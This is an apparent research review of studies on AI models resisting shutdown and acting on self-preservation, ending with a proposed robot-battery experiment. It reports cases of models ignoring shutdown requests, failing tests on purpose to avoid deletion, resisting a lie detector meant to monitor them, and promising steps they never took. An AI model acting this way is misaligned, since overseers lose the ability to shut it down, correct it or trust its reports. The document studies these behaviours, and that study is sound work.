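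Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they told it plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting. A one-week replication published by BlueDot found the same with o4-mini, which resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's wording and in none of 100 under the clarified wording. With a sample of that size, the true rate under the clarified wording could still be up to about 3 per cent.

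The original instructions were hardly ambiguous. The version that BlueDot's participant replicated included a request to allow shutdown even if the task was incomplete, which a person would probably have understood. But the results with clarified prompts do count against a strong survival goal, because a model with such a goal should not become fully compliant when someone specifies which instruction takes priority.

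A model that avoids shutdown to finish some arithmetic is a small example of what the instrumental argument predicts, so these results do not count against it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is reassuring mainly because the goal came from the prompt, where a person could change it.

More recent models usually stop when asked, at least while doing software work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of partly finished tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

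In those tests, a model could check a signature to confirm that a shutdown request came from its trusted operator. Without the check, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in the files that models read. Fable 5 stopped for 1 of 32 fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a real request, stopped for 26. Some of the apparent resistance is therefore uncertainty about who sent the request. However, some models verified a request and carried on anyway.

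A shutdown request of this kind is not an override, since it works only if the model acts on it.

### Different tests, different rates

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates from a broader test. A simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as accepting deletion, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed self-preservation 26 per cent of the time. The rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

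In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply about 1 per cent of the time or less when it could check the signature. The two studies measure different things. Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop work, while in many of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios the agent is told that it faces permanent deletion and that nobody will review what it does. Zhang and colleagues also count milder behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many owners would want. A figure for how strongly a model resists shutdown therefore means little unless the reader knows how the model was tested.

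### Imitation, the task or survival

These results have three competing explanations. A model may be imitating what people write about survival, it may be trying to finish its task, or it may have a goal of staying in operation.

Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation. Human writing is full of reasoning about scarce food and danger, and a model that learns to predict it may reproduce the same reasoning when its prompt mentions energy and death. University of California researchers, after finding that models protect other models from shutdown, similarly suggested that the models may have picked up the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Imitation is also the easiest way to explain why a robot responded to a broken dock by producing a musical.

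Pursuit of the task explains most of the shutdown results better than self-preservation does. It explains why ranking the instructions removed the resistance, and models often give the task as their reason for resisting. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, 12 to 26 per cent of non-compliant responses put the task first, depending on the type of work. A stated reason may not be the real one, but Zhang and colleagues also varied whether someone else could cover the work. When someone could, the share of conversations in which agents cited the task fell from 12 to 6 per cent, while the share in which they cited their own fate did not change.

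The same study has the best evidence that something beyond the task is involved. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of cases in which they cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios in which the agent makes the same decision but the harm falls on someone or something else.

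| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Labelling data to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Deleting the agent's own memory | 54% if it holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it does not |
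| Cutting a service to save money | 51% if the service is the agent | 64% if it is an ordinary tool |

Task completion doesn't easily explain the top two rows, because the agent's work is the same in both versions. But in the lower two rows, agents held on to their memory mostly when a clinic needed it, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. So the task and concern for other people account for much of this behaviour in current models, but not all of it.

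The remaining behavior could still be imitation. Many stories feature a machine that hides its abilities to avoid being replaced, and a model that has read them might fail a test on purpose without having any lasting goal of its own. To Zhang and colleagues, the private reasoning of Qwen 3.8 27B looked more like playing an assigned role than like self-protection. But gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preserving conversations and told the person so in only 17 of them, so if it was performing, much of the performance was not meant for the person.

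A survival goal could also originate in imitation, so the two explanations are compatible. A model could learn from human text to protect itself and then do so in situations unlike any story in that text.

### A test that would separate them

A robot with a low battery would suit such a test, because an experimenter can change the reason for recharging without changing the robot. Suppose a model steers a delivery robot that has enough charge to deliver its parcel or to reach the dock, but not both. The robot's owner has told the model to deliver the parcel first. The experimenter counts how often the model steers to the dock anyway, and then changes one fact at a time.

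| Change | If the model is imitating | If it cares about the task | If it has a survival goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second robot will make all later deliveries | Little change | Goes to the dock less | Little change |
| As above, but a flat battery also erases the model's memory | Goes more, as in stories | Little change | Goes more |
| As above, but the prompt doesn't mention robots, batteries or death | Goes less | Little change | Little change |

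The last row matters most, because the top two cannot be used to distinguish imitation from a survival goal. The prompt for that version might call the charge "level q" and say only that the model's records are lost when q reaches zero. The experimenter would have to check separately that the model understands this, since a model that didn't would also go to the dock less.

The test would still not show where a survival goal came from. To find that out, someone would have to train two models on the same text, except with stories about self-protecting machines removed for one model, which would be expensive.

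An experimenter would need about 53 runs of each version, far more than six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 24 and 5 per cent. Some runs should use a full battery, a comparison that Butter-Bench lacks. The score should depend on where the robot goes, regardless of what it writes, because in 35 per cent of the self-preserving conversations in Zhang and colleagues' study, the agent promised to take the step that the person needed and never took it.
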